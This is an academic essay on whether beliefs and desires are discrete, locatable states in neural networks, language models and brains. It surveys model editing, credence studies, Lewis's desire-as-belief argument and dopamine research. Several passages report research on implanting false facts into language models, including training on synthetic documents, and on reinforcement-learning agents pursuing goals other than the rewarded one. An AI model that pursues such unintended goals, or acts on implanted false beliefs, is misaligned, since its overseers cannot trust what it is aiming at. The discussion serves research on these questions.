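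In outline, the argument is this:

1. People ordinarily take beliefs to be meaningful, functionally discrete and causally active.
2. In networks of this kind, no separate part represents any single proposition.
3. So the representation of a single proposition plays no causal role in what such a network does.
4. If human memory consists of such networks, then, nothing in people fits the description of a belief, and beliefs don't exist, just as phlogiston doesn't.

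Ramsey and colleagues don't claim that human memory works like this network. Their argument also applies only if the network is a model of thinking itself. A tangle of neurons could run an orderly program that stores beliefs as separate entries, and the tangle would then be no evidence against beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues accept that anyone who finds the conclusion absurd can treat the argument as a reason to reject such networks as models of thinking.

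### Replies to the argument

A critic might identify a belief with a pattern of activity in the network instead of with its weights. When the first network processes "dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each proposition has its own such pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that the pattern disappears as soon as the network processes something else, whereas you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, without thinking about it today. The network's disposition to produce the pattern does last, but the same weights underlie all such dispositions, so Ramsey and colleagues see no way for one to be active while another is idle, as Clouseau's beliefs can be.

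They concede more to a critic who suspects that the network stores its propositions separately in some way nobody has noticed. They admit that finding such an encoding would seriously undermine their argument, though they think the critic must show that one is likely. Even a network with just two weights could have such an encoding. Suppose it answers one question with half the sum of its weights and another with half their difference, where 1 means true and 0 means false.

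| | First weight | Second weight | Dogs have fur (half the sum) | Cats have paws (half the difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the edit | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Each answer depends on both weights, so neither weight alone is the record of either proposition. An engineer can still erase the first proposition and keep the second by subtracting 1 from both weights. But if the network also answers a third question with half of its first weight, the same edit moves that answer from 1 to 0.5, and no other edit can erase the first proposition and keep both of the others. Knowing that propositions share weights is therefore not enough to tell whether one can be changed separately. To find out for a given network, someone has to try changing one proposition and see what else changes.

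That test works better for Henry than for Clouseau. If we erased Clouseau's belief about the hotel, he would still conclude from his belief about the train that the butler was lying, even if he had originally reasoned from the hotel. To learn which belief he used, we would have to follow the inference as it happened. A mind could pass one of these tests and fail the other, so "functionally discrete" covers two properties that need separate evidence.

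Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that folk psychology is a theory about the causes of behaviour and that it treats beliefs as more or less discrete. She adds that beliefs are seldom lost strictly one at a time, since somebody who forgets that he unplugged the phone also forgets that he unplugged something. She rejects the step from the second claim to the third. A representation spread across many weights can still have effects, and Ramsey and colleagues never argue that it can't.

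Egan also thinks that something one science treats as a unit need not be a unit for the science below it. Her example is the sickle-cell gene, which geneticists treat as a distinct cause even if its chemical structure has no special standing in biochemistry. The example isn't ideal, since Vernon Ingram showed in the 1950s that sickle-cell haemoglobin differs from the ordinary kind by a single amino acid, which is a very local difference. But her logical point still holds, and she can also cite Forster and Saidel's simple distributed network, in which a single representation can be added or deleted.

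Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, rejects the first claim. He regards everyday psychology as a skill of interpreting others, which people exercise well even when their theories about the mind are silly. If people are committed only to the idea that something in us implements our beliefs, as paper transactions implement an exchange of money, no discovery about networks could prove them wrong. Such a discovery might prove them wrong if they were committed to beliefs having the structure of sentences in the head, but Bogdan finds no evidence that they are, and he doesn't think introspection supplies any. His own spontaneous thinking strikes him as a drift of barely formed ideas, and if that counted as evidence about how the mind works, it would favor the networks.

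Bogdan is right that nobody who says Henry forgot his keys is proposing a theory of how the mind stores information. The Clouseau example is harder for him, because people assume that Clouseau reached his conclusion in one way or another, and they would be wrong if there were no fact about which. Egan's reply is better because it allows for such a fact and requires only that it hold at some level of description. But it doesn't help a designer much. Even if a belief is real and causally active at the psychological level, a designer who wants to alter it still has to find out which combination of weights makes it up.

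### Changing a single fact in a language model

Engineers can try to change a single belief in a language model, much as Henry lost a single belief during his nap. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published ROME, a method that adjusts one matrix of weights in a model's middle layers so that, for example, the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such edits are some evidence against Ramsey and colleagues, because the model's facts share weights, yet an engineer can target one of them.

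These edits are often imprecise. In 2023 Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found that if a prompt mentions the edited fact and then asks about something else, the model tends to give the new answer to that question too. It may say, for example, that the Louvre is also in Rome. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested edited models by letting them write out their answers freely, as in ordinary use. Single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 96.8% in earlier, more lenient tests, and the methods failed badly after 1,000 edits in a row.

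An edit can also change too little. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) tested how deeply models believe facts that engineers have implanted. It checked whether a model applied the new fact to related questions, kept to it when challenged, and represented it internally much as it represents ordinary knowledge. Edits aimed at particular weights did badly on these tests. The method that came closest to producing a belief was training the model on many artificial documents written as if the new fact were true, which involves no attempt to locate the belief inside the model. This often did well, though not when the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

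Anyone who scores such edits has to decide which further changes follow from the new belief and which are damage. A model that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome should give new directions to the tower but still place the Louvre in Paris. Whether it should still say that Parisians saw the tower go up in the 1880s depends on whether the tower was moved to Rome or was always there, and the sentence "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" fits both cases. Ramsey and colleagues allow that gaining one belief often brings others with it, so expecting further changes is consistent with calling beliefs discrete. But the concept of a belief doesn't specify how much else has to change, and an engineer needs to know that before she can tell whether she has changed only one belief.

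How firmly a model holds a fact also depends on related facts. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that the language model Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Adding misleading context reduced its accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. For example, it always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until other agents in the conversation agreed on Jacob Palis.

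Xu and colleagues then built a set of 2,000 facts, each with about eight related facts, and measured how reliably models answered questions about the related ones. They looked only at facts that a model always got right when asked about them alone. Under pressure from other agents, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the 35% of these facts whose related facts it knew best, and by 28.8 points on the 35% whose related facts it knew worst. An engineer could therefore insert a fact into a model and get the right answer every time she asked about it, but the model may still abandon that fact when other agents disagree.

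### A world model in the whole policy

An agent's success may show that it has a great deal of information about its surroundings, even if nobody can find a particular belief in it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove this in *General agents contain world models* for agents that can pursue many different goals. They define a world model as an estimate of how likely each next state is, given any current state and action.

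The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action and never changes over time. The agent is given a goal, which can be a sequence of steps, such as the operations needed to repair a machine, or a choice between sequences, such as repairing the machine or finding an engineer and alerting her. For every goal with up to n successive steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent learned, what it is made of, or whether its preferences are consistent.

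The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which alternative it goes for. Suppose a robot has to push a stiff door 100 times, and can aim either for the door to open at most k times or for it to open more than k times, with a different first move for each aim. If it goes for "more than k" when k is 69 and "at most k" when k is 70, the door probably opens on about 70% of pushes. The robot need not report this number or have it written down anywhere. Richens and colleagues show that estimates of this kind can't be far from the true probability P:

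error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an even chance and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 if n is 51 and at most 0.01 if n is 5,001. An agent that does only half as well as possible still has an error of at most 0.14 when n is 51. The bound is weaker for rare events, because a small absolute error can be many times the size of a tiny probability. There is no such bound for an agent that pursues only the immediate results of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one, can't give any useful estimate of the probabilities.

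This is consistent with the case of the medical system, whose past choices did not settle what it expected of patients on the second drug. That system had one goal and had not acted under the new conditions, whereas in the theorem an observer can set many goals and see what the agent would do for each. The theorem also supports part of the ordinary picture of belief, since the agent's behavior reflects information about the same world whichever goal it has.

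The theorem doesn't show where in the agent the information is. The recovery method uses only the policy, so it would work equally well on an enormous table with a correct response for every history and every goal. No row of that table holds a map, so an engineer would again have no single entry to edit. Saying that the agent contains a world model is then like saying that addition happens in the whole computer. The theorem is also little help in finding false beliefs. It guarantees only that the recovered model is close to the truth, and closer the more capable the agent is, but a designer often wants to know about the remaining errors.

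### What would count as a belief inside a network

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why it makes sense to look inside language models. Inferring credences from bets works only if the agent cares about the winnings. A language model can't receive money, and it isn't clear that it would care about money if it could. But engineers can read every number inside a model, alter any of them, and restart it from exactly the same state, which nobody can do with a person.

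Some critics think there are no beliefs to find in a language model, because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what training rewards with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and they came to track the truth about some things because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might likewise mark sentences internally as true or false and use those marks to select its output.

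Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling such a mark belief-like, and a representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy means that the mark should generally be right about matters on which the model has enough information. Coherence rules out, for example, marking both a statement and its negation as true. Uniformity requires the mark to work in the same way across subjects. Use requires the model to rely on the mark when it produces its output. They wouldn't count a representation that played this role in a way no researcher could measure or interpret, because they want one that is also useful to the people studying the model.

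The four criteria do not include functional discreteness. A model could mark every sentence it reads as true or false along a single internal scale, and an engineer could read that scale without finding a separate record of each fact. The mark also exists only while the model is processing the sentence, and only the weights last between conversations, so Ramsey and colleagues' complaint about activation patterns applies to the mark.

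In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein separate the question of whether language models represent the world from the question of whether they have stable enough dispositions to act to have beliefs and desires. They think there is strong evidence that models represent the world. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a model called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers could then use probes to read from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite experiments in which changing a model's internal activity changed its output. On whether models have stable enough dispositions to act, they find models' behaviour in games suggestive but inconclusive.

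### One credence behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested those dispositions without examining the models' internal states. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the villain in games of Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 separate questions about the same unknown fact. In three of them, the models had to say how likely it was, in different formats. In the other 13, they had to make decisions, such as whether to test the patient.

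They then tried to explain all 16 answers to a case by a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's credence. For each yes-or-no question, they assumed that

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z

where a and b are constants for that question and b is positive, so that a higher credence always makes "yes" more likely. If a is 0 and b is 3, for instance, a model with a credence of 0.6 says yes about 77% of the time. Smolin and Wilder worked out z from one group of answers and used it to predict the others. With the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

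Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. A model might be told to say yes if the probability was above one-third, told that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that would win two points or lose one. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to bet than to say yes in the other versions. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest model. Smolin and Wilder think that even the weaker models' answers may depend on one underlying credence, which the models convert into decisions inconsistently. If so, when a model reports conflicting probabilities, as Qwen did in the study by Li and colleagues, each may be an imperfect measure of that credence.

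This is good evidence of coherence by Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. It is also some evidence of uniformity, since a rule fitted to two domains predicted decisions in the third. The result hardly depends on accuracy, because z can predict what a model will do even when the model is wrong. The evidence about use is indirect, because although the decisions vary with z as they would if the models relied on a credence, nobody located such a credence and altered it.

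It is also unclear how long the credence lasts. The model was given the patient's record with every question, so it could have made a fresh estimate each time. In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had just written. The models therefore formed much of their credence during a conversation and would not have carried it into the next one. The weights would contain, at best, a tendency to produce estimates in a certain range.

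### How a belief fares among other beliefs

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) does examine models' internals. It points out that a model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" while also treating "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief about Oslo would then be more fragile than its belief about Paris, even though the two look equally strong when considered separately.

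They trained probes on the internal activity of 12 models to sort statements into true, false and neither, the last group being about invented things such as a city called Norminsk. They count a statement as a belief if the probe classifies it as true. To see how a belief P holds up beside another statement x that the model doesn't reject, they gave the model the sentence "Given x, P" and applied a probe to that. The stability of P is the fraction of such statements x for which its probability stays above a threshold:

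stability of P = (number of x for which P stays above the threshold) ÷ (number of x tried)

The threshold is the lowest probability of truth among the statements the probe counted as beliefs. In the typical model, average stability was 0.88 for beliefs about the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for what drugs treat. A belief's probability on its own accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability.

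Dies and colleagues then paired beliefs that were equally probable but differed in stability, and had a simulated user dispute each one three times. After each challenge, they measured how far the model's support for its first answer had moved in either direction. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, with medians between 0.011 and 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the whole 95% confidence interval was above zero in only 11 combinations. The direction is fairly consistent, but stability doesn't reliably predict how a particular model will respond.

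The study by Dies and colleagues is most informative about coherence. At most 0.21% of the pairs they examined met their coherence conditions exactly, but adjusting each probability, typically by 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points, made the rest coherent. The evidence on accuracy is harder to interpret, because they trained the probes to predict which statements are true. If a model shares a common misconception, a probe that classifies it as false may have misread the model, or may have done exactly what its training rewarded. The scores also varied with the choice of probe and the method of estimating conditional probabilities, although different estimates ranked beliefs in broadly similar ways. The study's evidence that models use these beliefs is a correlation between the probes' readings and the models' later behaviour.

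It also does not show whether a model could lose one belief and keep the rest. A person can consider what would follow if Oslo were in Sweden without coming to believe that it is. Similarly, a model that reads "Given x, P" does not necessarily gain the belief that x.

### Strengthening one answer against another

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, come closest to testing whether a model uses its beliefs. They define a belief by its effect on what a model goes on to write, whether or not it is true. They gave two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, questions with misleading introductions. In one prompt, they attributed to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* the false claim that Fiat made a car called the Infiniti QX, then asked who made it. The model reasoned in writing before answering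 "Nissan" or "Fiat".

As the model reasoned, the researchers copied its internal states, one at a time, into a separate run of the same model. That run began "Sure, I'll tell you about", and if its continuation mentioned Nissan, they counted Nissan as present in the state. The share of states with Nissan present minus the share with Fiat present indicates which answer was dominant.

On factual questions with no misleading introduction, Gemma's median score was 0.45 in favour of the true answer. It fell to 0.34 when the prompt mentioned the false answer in a neutral sentence, and to −0.35 when the prompt asserted it. So the score depends on what the prompt claims, not only on which names it contains. The false answer was also more dominant when the claim came from an encyclopaedia than from an anonymous Reddit post.

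Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues next took a state in which only the losing answer was present and added it to the model's activity at intervals as it reasoned. They did this for 100 factual questions and 100 puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The balance between the two answers moved in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and which answer they were strengthening, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is causal evidence, which the other two studies lack. But they counted any movement in the intended direction as a success, even if the model's final answer stayed the same.

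The researchers also strengthened something less than a whole belief. A state from which one can read "Nissan" represents a company, whereas the belief is that this company made the car. The same reading could appear in a model that was considering Nissan, denying that Nissan made the car, or expecting the user to mention it. The researchers average over many states to reduce the influence of passing mentions, and the neutral sentence is a further check.

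Another result makes it harder to call the measured state a belief. Gemma's score fell furthest, to −0.49, when the prompt contained a false claim and told the model to treat whatever the user said as absolutely authoritative. A person given the same instruction could say "Fiat" while still certain that the right answer was Nissan, and we would explain her answer by her wish to do as she was told. In the model, the instruction to obey and the evidence from an encyclopaedia moved the score in the same direction, so an engineer could not tell from the score alone whether the model had changed its mind about the car or was going along with the user.

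## Desire: whether one state plays all the roles given to it

If an engineer could find Gemma's desire to obey the user separately from its belief about the car, she would know which of the two had changed the score. To find the desire, she has to know how to recognise one, and people usually use several signs at once.

Suppose a man wants his daughter to visit. He phones to invite her, is pleased when she comes, and thinks of her visit as good. If she stays longer on evenings when he cooks curry, he may start cooking it more often without noticing why. His desire moves him to act, its satisfaction pleases him, it presents the visit as good, and it governs what he learns from reward. If one state plays all four roles, a researcher can identify it by any of them, but if different states play them, the state the researcher finds will depend on which role was used to look for it.

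### Which mark makes a state a desire

On the simplest action-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about, which implies that a woman with a stutter wants to stutter. A better version, like Stalnaker's definition, also takes account of the agent's beliefs, but Dennis Stampe found a counterexample to it too. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and the thought makes him so nervous that he serves that way. He did what he believed would produce a double fault, but he didn't want one.

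Ruth Millikan and David Papineau define a desire as a state whose function is to produce action. This excludes the tennis player's belief, which makes him double fault but doesn't have the function of doing so. However, people have desires that no action could serve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire gives the example of wanting a committee to decide in one's favour regardless of what one does.

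Other philosophers define desire by pleasure. Galen Strawson imagines creatures that have feelings but no disposition to act, and thinks they would want whatever would please them. His critics reply that people normally feel pleasure because they are getting what they want, so the desire must be separate from the pleasure. A third group defines desire by goodness, either as a belief that something is good or as a state, like perception, in which it seems good. But rats seem to want to get away from cats, even though they probably don't represent anything as good, which is a problem for this view.

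In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder asks whether the essential mark of desire is action, pleasure or reward. He rejects action mainly because intentions and habits also move people to act, and pleasure partly because, in mild depression, a person's pleasure seems to fade more than her desires do. On his theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive learning by reward. For example, when a father who wants his daughter to come sees that she has, his representation of her presence helps to release dopamine, a chemical signal that spreads widely through the brain and strengthens the tendencies he has just acted on. Desires normally lead to action and pleasure too, but a creature incapable of either could still have desires if it could represent things and learn from them in this way.

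Carolyn Morillo used the same kind of neuroscience to conclude that desires are episodes of pleasure. She takes the release of dopamine to be pleasure itself, whereas Schroeder takes it to be one of the causes of pleasure. They agree about which brain system matters but disagree about which mark of desire it provides.

Because hunger comes and goes, Schroeder treats wanting food as a means to the more constant aim of keeping substances such as blood sugar and salt near fixed levels. A reviewer of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds it implausible that this is all a hungry child reaching for a roll wants for its own sake. The reviewer also points out that dopamine carries a mixture of signals. Some reflect novelty and uncertainty, and 14% of the dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in response to unpleasant things such as pain, at least while the animal has some prospect of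 controlling them.

Schroeder gives neuroscientists something more specific to look for than a bare disposition to act. It is less clear that the state they would find is a determiner, a compact state through which someone could specify the agent's effects. Suppose a surgeon stopped the father's representation of his daughter's presence from releasing dopamine. The father would no longer learn from her visits in the same way, but he would keep phoning her and cooking curry until new learning replaced those habits.

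### Whether a desire could be a belief

If desiring something were just believing it to be good, an engineer would have only one kind of state to look for. In "Desire as Belief" (1988), David Lewis used decision theory to test a precise version of this idea. He measured desire on a scale from 0 to 1, and asked whether a rational agent's desire for A could always equal her credence that A is good:

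V(A) = P(A is good)

Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that her town will build a bridge and an even chance that a bridge would be good, and she thinks the two are unrelated. By this equation, the strength of her desire for the bridge is 1/2. A cynical councillor whom she trusts then tells her that if the bridge is a bad idea, the council is certain to build it. This rules out only the possibility that the bridge is bad and the council doesn't build it.

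| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Built and good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Built and bad | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not built, but would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not built, and would be bad | 1/4 | 0 |
| Credence that it is good | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Credence that it is good, given that it is built | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Lewis also assumed that learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is, an assumption now called Invariance. If the woman learned that the council was going to build the bridge, then by the equation her desire for it would equal the credence in the last row. By Invariance, her desire must already have that strength, so the last two rows have to be equal. They are equal before the councillor speaks but not afterwards, even though she has only updated on evidence in the standard way. His remark raised her credence that a bridge would be good, but it gave her no information about how good the bridge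 would be if the council built it, and so no reason to want it more.

*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) replies that Invariance is false in the theory Lewis was using. In Jeffrey's decision theory, the value of a proposition measures how welcome news of it would be, given what the agent already expects. Once she is certain that the council will build the bridge, hearing it is no longer news, so the proposition's value falls to that of something she knew all along. Socrates makes a similar point in Plato's *Symposium* when he claims that nobody can desire what he already has.

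This removes a step from Lewis's proof but doesn't save the simple equation, because the paper gives a separate counterexample to any version on which things are either good or not, with no degrees. It defends versions with many levels of goodness, including John Broome's proposal in *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991) that the strength of a rational desire equals the expected goodness of its object. But even these versions are consistent with decision theory only if the content of a proposition such as "the bridge would be good" can vary.

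Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, had already used the same possibility. If what is good depends partly on the agent's own state of mind, a change in her credences can also change which proposition counts as "the bridge would be good", and Lewis's proof no longer applies because it assumes that this proposition stays fixed. Lewis had foreseen this way out and thought it too easy, since almost any strength of desire matches the probability of some proposition. Hájek and Pettit answer that some established accounts of "good" and "right" tie their meaning to the agent's state of mind, so nobody has to pick the proposition just to make the numbers match.

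Their answer may save the thesis, but it makes the thesis less useful to an engineer. The engineer could find the belief that matches the woman's desire today, but a different belief would match it after the woman learned something. The thesis is also about how strong a rational agent's desires should be. It doesn't imply that the agent's desires and beliefs about goodness are the same states, and many people fail to want what they think is good.

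### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine produced pleasure, so Kent Berridge and his colleagues expected rats with disrupted dopamine to enjoy sugar less. They ran a sweet solution into each rat's mouth and watched its face, because rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. In some rats they had used a toxin to destroy 98–99% of the dopamine in two brain regions. Robinson and Berridge report in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024) that these rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but reacted to the sweet taste just as ordinary rats do.

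Conversely, when the researchers used an electrode to promote dopamine release, rats became intensely eager to eat but showed no more enjoyment of their food, according to Berridge's *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*. In later studies of people, drugs that block dopamine reduced how much they said they wanted a food or drug, but not how much they said they liked it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, gave normal ratings to chocolate milkshakes even when they were apathetic about such things.

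Robinson and Berridge use "wanting", in quotation marks, for the pull that dopamine gives to rewards and the cues that predict them, because this pull can happen without conscious desire. In one study, cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an injection. One gave them salt water, and the other a dose of cocaine too small for them to feel or to have a measurable effect on their heart and circulation. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. An action-based theory implies that they wanted the cocaine, although they denied it and got no pleasure from it.

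According to Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, repeated drug use can make a susceptible person's dopamine system overreact to drug cues for months or years. The person then wants the drug more and more, even if they like it no better than before. This explains why people often relapse long after their withdrawal symptoms have gone, which the older theory that addicts take drugs to escape withdrawal does not.

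Some evidence still favours the older view of dopamine. A rat drinking sugar water licks in bursts, and diluting the sugar shortens them. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* describes experiments in which a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor shortened the bursts in much the same way, as if the sugar had become less pleasant. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* answers that a rat at a spout has to approach it and keep drinking, so its licking depends on how much it wants the sugar as well as on how much it likes it. The rat doesn't have to pursue the sugar when an experimenter puts it straight into its mouth.

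That is a good reason to trust the facial reactions more, although it would hardly persuade someone who thought they were mere reflexes. But the reactions change with experience, which a fixed reflex to sweetness would not do. After training designed to make them dislike the sweet taste, the rats with almost no dopamine gaped at it and shook their heads.

The same result separates wanting from learning, since those rats had learned a new dislike while pursuing nothing. *Dopamine in the Brain* describes an experiment on mice genetically altered so that they couldn't make dopamine. When researchers gave them caffeine, which roused them through an unknown mechanism, the mice learned where in a maze to find food. They showed what they had learned on a later day, after another drug had restored their dopamine.

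These experiments challenge Schroeder's theory, which holds that learning by reward is essential to desire and that the brain carries out this learning through the dopamine signal. He could answer that his theory concerns only the strengthening of habits by reward, which differs from learning where food is. To support that answer, someone would have to show that reward can't strengthen habits in animals without dopamine.

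What an animal wants can also differ from what it has learned to value. Rats normally dislike a very salty taste, and they come to dislike a sound or smell that regularly accompanies it. But *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes how such a cue becomes attractive when the rat is short of salt. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* points out that rats in this state will seek salt even if they have never been short of it before, and so have had no chance to learn that it is now worth having. Knowing everything a rat has learned from reward is therefore not enough to predict what it will pursue.

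Theories of desire disagree about whether a rat with almost no dopamine wants sugar. An action-based theory implies that it doesn't, because it would starve sooner than cross the cage for some, while a pleasure-based theory implies that it does, because it enjoys sugar as much as ever. Both can accept everything the experimenters observed. More experiments on this rat won't settle which theory is right, because the disagreement is about which of the rat's states should be called desire.

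Dopamine has a very large effect on what an animal does but doesn't determine it. Newer drugs for Parkinson's disease that act directly on dopamine receptors produce compulsions in 15% or more of the patients who take them. These include compulsions to gamble, shop, have sex, use the internet or pursue a hobby. Many of these patients have more than one compulsion, and the compulsions typically decline when the doctor reduces the dose. The drug makes patients pursue a target more intensely but doesn't determine which target they pursue. In Calcott's terms, dopamine is closer to a permissive cause than to an instructive one. Choosing the target would require knowing what makes a particular cue attractive, which in the salt experiments depends jointly on the rat's learning and the state of its body.

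### Whether neurons encode value

Some neuroscientists think they have found something more specific, a signal for how much an animal values each option. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad let monkeys choose between two juices in varying amounts. If a monkey chose one drop of grape juice about as often as three drops of apple, they inferred that grape was worth three times as much to it. They recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, while the monkeys chose. Some neurons fired in proportion to the value of one of the juices on offer, and others in proportion to the value of whichever juice the monkey chose. Their firing didn't depend on which side of the screen a juice appeared on or which way the monkey moved its eyes to choose it.

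The experimenters calculated the values from the monkeys' choices, so they found a correlation between neurons' firing and a number that summarised behaviour. The neurons seem to represent utility on a single scale for different goods, but they could produce the same correlation by tracking something else that increases with value, such as how much attention an offer attracts.

In 2021 Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued that brains may not normally choose by computing values on a common scale. An animal can learn directly which action to take in which situation, or use a rule of thumb that compares options one feature at a time. A monkey that chose this way would resemble the agent with a table of responses. An observer could fit values to its choices, as researchers have fitted utilities to the choices of language models, even if no such values existed inside the monkey.

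The best evidence on the other side comes from a 2020 experiment in which Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues altered the neurons' activity by passing electric currents through the same brain region in monkeys. Weak currents biased the monkeys' choices as if the currents had raised the value of particular offers, and strong currents made the choices more erratic. This is hard to explain if the activity merely accompanies choice. But it is compatible with Hayden and Niv's suggestion that animals often choose in other ways, because a monkey that makes hundreds of choices between two juices has good reason to compare them on one scale.

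Even if these neurons encode value, they are poor candidates for a determiner. They signal how much the monkey values the juices in front of it, and an experimenter can change which one it chooses this time by raising that signal. But raising the signal doesn't let her control what the monkey will value when it is no longer thirsty or when someone offers it a companion instead of a drink. Padoa-Schioppa also found in 2009 that the neurons adjust their firing to the range of values on offer. The same firing rate can therefore represent a small value in one session and a large one in another, and nobody can infer a lasting preference from it without knowing what else was available.

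### Reward, goal and representation in trained networks

Engineers who write the reward function used to train a network by reinforcement learning may still not know what desire to attribute to it. In 2022 Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues published experiments in which they trained agents on a video game where a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

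The agents were rewarded for getting the coin, but the goal they appeared to pursue was reaching the end of the level. Whatever state inside the network produced this behaviour is distinct from both the reward and the apparent goal, and it can't be identified by watching the agent play. It might represent the end of the level as a destination, or it might be just a strong habit of moving right. The reward function was part of the training program, not the network, so rewriting it after training had finished wouldn't change how the agent played.

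On an action-based theory, these agents wanted to reach the end of the level. On Schroeder's theory, it is doubtful that they wanted anything, because the game's code detected the coin and issued the reward without using any representation of the coin the network may have had. Both the engineers' "reward" and the father's strengthen whatever led up to them, but the father's depends on a representation in his own brain.

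In 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues looked inside another of these networks, which controlled a mouse in a maze. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right-hand corner. When it was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven channels in the middle of the network that tracked where the cheese was. Each channel was a grid of numbers laid out like the maze, and by changing these numbers they could partly control where the mouse went.

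Like the grid planner's goal entry, the channels are compact, and an engineer can understand them and use them to send the mouse to many different places. But they gave only partial control, because the network represented the cheese's location in several places at once and still tended to send the mouse to the corner. The channels might also be more like the planner's map than its goal. Changing where the network represents the cheese could be like moving the charging station on that map, which did not change the planner's goal.

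Petersson (2000), in *Belief & Desire*, illustrates the difficulty with an automatic pilot that has a stored map and a stored destination. Both are parts of one steering system and make the rudder respond to satellite signals, so a part's effect on the rudder is no evidence of whether it is the belief or the desire. Michael Smith proposed telling them apart by what happens when the agent perceives that something is not so. A belief that it is so tends to disappear, whereas a desire for it tends to persist and to move the agent to bring it about. Petersson objects that some desires fade when their object is absent and others last while the agent is enjoying it, as when somebody in a warm bath wants to stay there.

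Smith's test is informative about the mouse, even though it doesn't define desire. If someone moves the cheese, the activity in the eleven channels moves with it, so the channels behave as a belief about the cheese should. Whatever makes the network send the mouse towards the cheese rather than away from it should stay the same wherever the cheese is. We can't tell from the channels alone what that is, or what determines whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner.

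*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looks for similar states in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The researchers gave the model a text grid with symbols for the walls, its own position and a goal square marked G. They told it to reach G in as few steps as possible, one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from completely open to maze-like.

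The model made a best possible move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Rotating a grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start with the goal made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to where G was rather than to incidental features of the layout. In another version, it had to fetch a key and unlock a door before it could reach G, and it always succeeded.

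The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Given two equally short routes to G, it took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time. Nobody had told it to collect keys, and the researchers suggest that it had learned to associate them with progress in games and that the instruction to reach G didn't fully suppress this association.

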